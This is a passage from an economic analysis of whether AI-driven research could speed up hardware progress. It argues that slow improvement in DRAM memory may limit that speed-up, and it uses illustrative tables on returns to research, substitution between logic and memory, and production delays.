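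So the hardware loop speeds up only if the lower r is above 1. It speeds up with 5 for logic and 1.2 for memory, but not if memory's value is 0.7. These values are illustrative too. The 5 describes compute per dollar over several decades and includes better chip designs, while the 1.2 describes DRAM density over one decade. When both were measured using company accounts from 2014 to 2024, logic and memory came out about equal. If logic's r were also near 1, the combined r would be low regardless of memory.

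Progress can still be slow above the threshold. In the next table, hardware is a single technology that starts out growing 14% a year, λ is 0.6, and research effort grows in proportion to compute.

| r | Change in growth rate per doubling of compute | Years until compute is 1,000 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +39% | 15 |
| 1.2 | +7% | 38 |
| 1 | None | 53 |
| 0.7 | −16% | 146 |

If AI made research much faster from the start, all these times would shorten in proportion. The times for r = 5 and r = 1.2 differ by about 23 years, even though growth accelerates in both cases. The times for r = 1.2 and r = 1 differ by about 15 years. A forecast therefore depends on the value of r as well as on whether it is above or below 1.

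### What software adds

Software progress lowers the r that hardware needs for overall progress to speed up. Davidson and colleagues add the r values of separate loops, so software with an r of 1.2, their central estimate, and hardware with an r of 0.7 would give a total of 1.9. Progress would then speed up, although hardware alone would not be enough. With software at the bottom of their range, 0.4, the total would be 1.1, which is still enough.

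The growth rates of software and hardware can be added because their improvements multiply. A program that needs half as many operations is worth as much as a chip that is twice as fast. Logic and memory do not multiply this way when they are used in fixed proportions, because halving the cost of one does not change the cost of the other.

For a memory-bound program, however, only software improvements that save memory increase output. A training method that reaches the same ability with less arithmetic but produces a model of the same size would not let a chip run more copies of an AI researcher. The relevant r for software is the number of doublings in useful output per byte stored or moved, which the usual estimates don't show because they measure computation.

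### Substituting logic for memory

Designers can use less memory per unit of compute, for example by storing numbers in fewer bits, sharing caches or recomputing values instead of storing them. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they do this. It is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to memory rises when memory becomes 1% more expensive relative to logic. If the ratio is fixed, the elasticity is zero.

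The table again assumes that logic gets 20% cheaper a year and memory 5%, with each making up half the cost at the start. The last column assumes an r of 5 for logic and 0.7 for memory.

| Elasticity | Cost after ten years (start = 100) | Memory's share after ten years | Yearly fall in cost after ten years | Long-run combined r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 85% | 7.3% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 70% | 9.6% | 0.7 |
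| 1 | 25 | 50% | 12.8% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 18 | 15% | 18.0% | 5 |

If the elasticity of substitution between memory and logic is above 0 but below 1, memory's share of cost still keeps rising and the combined r still tends to memory's, though more slowly than with no substitution. At an elasticity of 1, the shares stay constant, and the combined r is the average of the two values weighted by those shares. Above 1, designers switch to logic so readily that memory's share of cost falls toward zero and the combined r tends to logic's.

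Recent spending suggests an elasticity well below 1. Epoch AI estimates that spending on memory relative to logic rose by about 30% between early 2024 and late 2025. If logic's price had stayed the same, that rise and the 35% increase in HBM's price would imply an elasticity of about 0.1. This estimate is crude because the two increases cover different periods and AI models were also growing. Designers need years to change their chips and models, so the elasticity over decades is probably higher.

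Manufacturers make SRAM on logic chips, but it costs too much per bit to be a good substitute for DRAM. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts the cost of an SRAM bit at more than 20 times that of a DRAM bit, and Patel and colleagues put it at a hundred times or more. Even if SRAM became 5% cheaper every year relative to DRAM, closing a 20-fold gap would take 58 years. SRAM cells are now shrinking more slowly than DRAM cells, so the gap may be widening.

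Savings in software look more promising, but each one can happen only once. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts their size fourfold, which equals about 28 years of memory progress at 5% a year. Another fourfold cut would need 1-bit weights, and this method could go no further. If designers find a new saving of similar size every decade or two, memory's slow progress would matter little.

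Demand can also shift toward memory. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* points out that this moves more of the work to the phase limited by memory bandwidth. An AI system doing chip research would probably work this way. If so, the number of AI researchers a data centre can run would depend more on its memory bandwidth than on its peak compute.

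### More memory factories

If memory gets cheaper only slowly, companies can still make more of it. In the two-part model, keeping memory and logic in fixed proportions takes more memory silicon per unit of logic silicon over time. If the 20% and 5% rates reflect how much silicon each part needs, memory area per unit of logic area must rise by 19% a year, doubling every four years. In a package with eight times as much memory silicon as GPU silicon, that ratio would have to rise to about 45 after ten years.

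Progress could accelerate through the chip-production loop. Davidson and colleagues argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, so output doubles with each doubling of inputs even if technology doesn't improve. Any improvement in the robots would then accelerate progress. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that, with plentiful AI labour but today's physical technology, self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year. If robots became twice as easy to make, their growth rate would double.

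Growth at that pace would far exceed the 19% a year that memory needs, so the loop would still speed up even if memory research had an r near zero. But robots that can do all the physical work are some way off, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip production last. The loop would also have to include makers of specialised equipment, such as the tools for through-silicon vias.

Building more factories would not lower the cost per bit unless robots made the factories cheaper to build and run. Memory would still dominate the cost of hardware, but it would no longer limit how much hardware exists.

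### Delays

New memory technology reaches customers slowly. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes months to bring a new chip technology into factories, and that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year, judging by how fast Nvidia's AI revenue has doubled.

Those delays differ between logic and memory. A company can start making a new processor design within weeks if the design uses an existing process, and redesigned processors have provided much of the growth in AI compute. Denser DRAM requires a new process, with new etching recipes, sometimes new machines, and a long effort to raise yields. Even after production starts, SK hynix needs about a year to raise its 1c process from 10% to 35% of its output.

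In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop its generation time. He argues that economists' usual equations make the fastest kind of growth, which reaches infinity by a fixed date, look easier to achieve than it is, because their power-law form allows nothing between that and ordinary exponential growth. Other equations allow growth in between. For example, if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the technology level, progress speeds up forever but never reaches infinity.

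Suppose each generation of memory takes two years and makes it 30% denser, which is about 14% a year. If AI made each generation's gain 1.5 times the last one, from 30% to 45% and then 68%, density would grow ever faster but would still be finite on any given date, because only a finite number of two-year generations would have passed. If each generation instead took 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many would fit into ten years. Ord concludes that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when the generation time could no longer shrink.

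For memory, that time includes physical steps that extra research cannot skip, such as etching deep holes, running test wafers and equipping a production line. Davidson and colleagues' general reply to such worries is that the slowest parts of chip research, such as basic materials science, contribute only a small part of progress, and that AI will shorten the delays. This reply is weaker for memory because memory makes up most of what designers spend on an accelerator's parts. AI might still cut the number of test wafers by predicting which recipes will work.

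### New cells and help from logic

In the model, the 4F² cell design raises the level of memory technology once, by at most 0.6 doublings, but leaves r unchanged, whereas 3D DRAM could change r.

If 3D DRAM raised memory's r from 0.7 to 2 for five doublings of research, memory would improve about 1,000-fold instead of 11-fold. The loop would speed up for as long as the higher r lasted. That might be only one or two decades, because flash density has grown more slowly since 2021.

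Progress in logic could also help memory directly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

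Even a weak effect of this kind would matter for the two-part model. Suppose every doubling of logic technology brought an extra 0.1 doublings of memory, on top of what memory research achieves. With an r of 5 for logic, each doubling of research would add 0.5 doublings to memory, raising memory's r from 0.7 to 1.2. Logic processes can already help with HBM4's base die and the circuits around 4F² cells, but neither use makes the capacitors smaller.

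Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That is more reassuring about tasks AI has yet to learn than about a component that improves slowly even when AI does all the research on it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves a model with several research sectors to future work, and the sectors it proposes are software, data and hardware, which would still combine logic and memory.

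### Observations that would tell the cases apart

These possibilities would leave different traces in the data, as long as analysts compare prices from one slump with prices from another.

| Case | Memory's share of hardware cost | Cost per bit | Memory silicon per unit of logic silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions, low returns to memory research | Rises | Nearly flat | Rises steadily |
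| Easy substitution | Steady or falling | Nearly flat | Roughly steady |
| A new cell design that keeps improving | Falls | Falls quickly for several generations | Steady or falling |
| Many more memory factories | High | Nearly flat, unless factories get much cheaper | Rises, along with total accelerator output |

Memory's share of cost is the most useful single measure for telling substitution from fixed proportions, but a shortage can raise it without any change in technology. The number of bytes that new chips can load per operation is a useful check, and it has moved in both directions. Nvidia's Rubin has more bandwidth per 16-bit operation than the B200, which suggests that designers still think memory is worth paying for. It has less per 4-bit operation, which suggests that they are substituting logic for memory.

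It will take longer to tell whether an improvement in DRAM is lasting or a single jump. The first 3D DRAM product could be denser than today's chips but no cheaper per bit. The cost of the second and third generations from the same maker would show whether adding layers keeps lowering the cost per bit. ETNews expects the first generation around 2030, so at two or three years per generation, the third would arrive in the mid-2030s.
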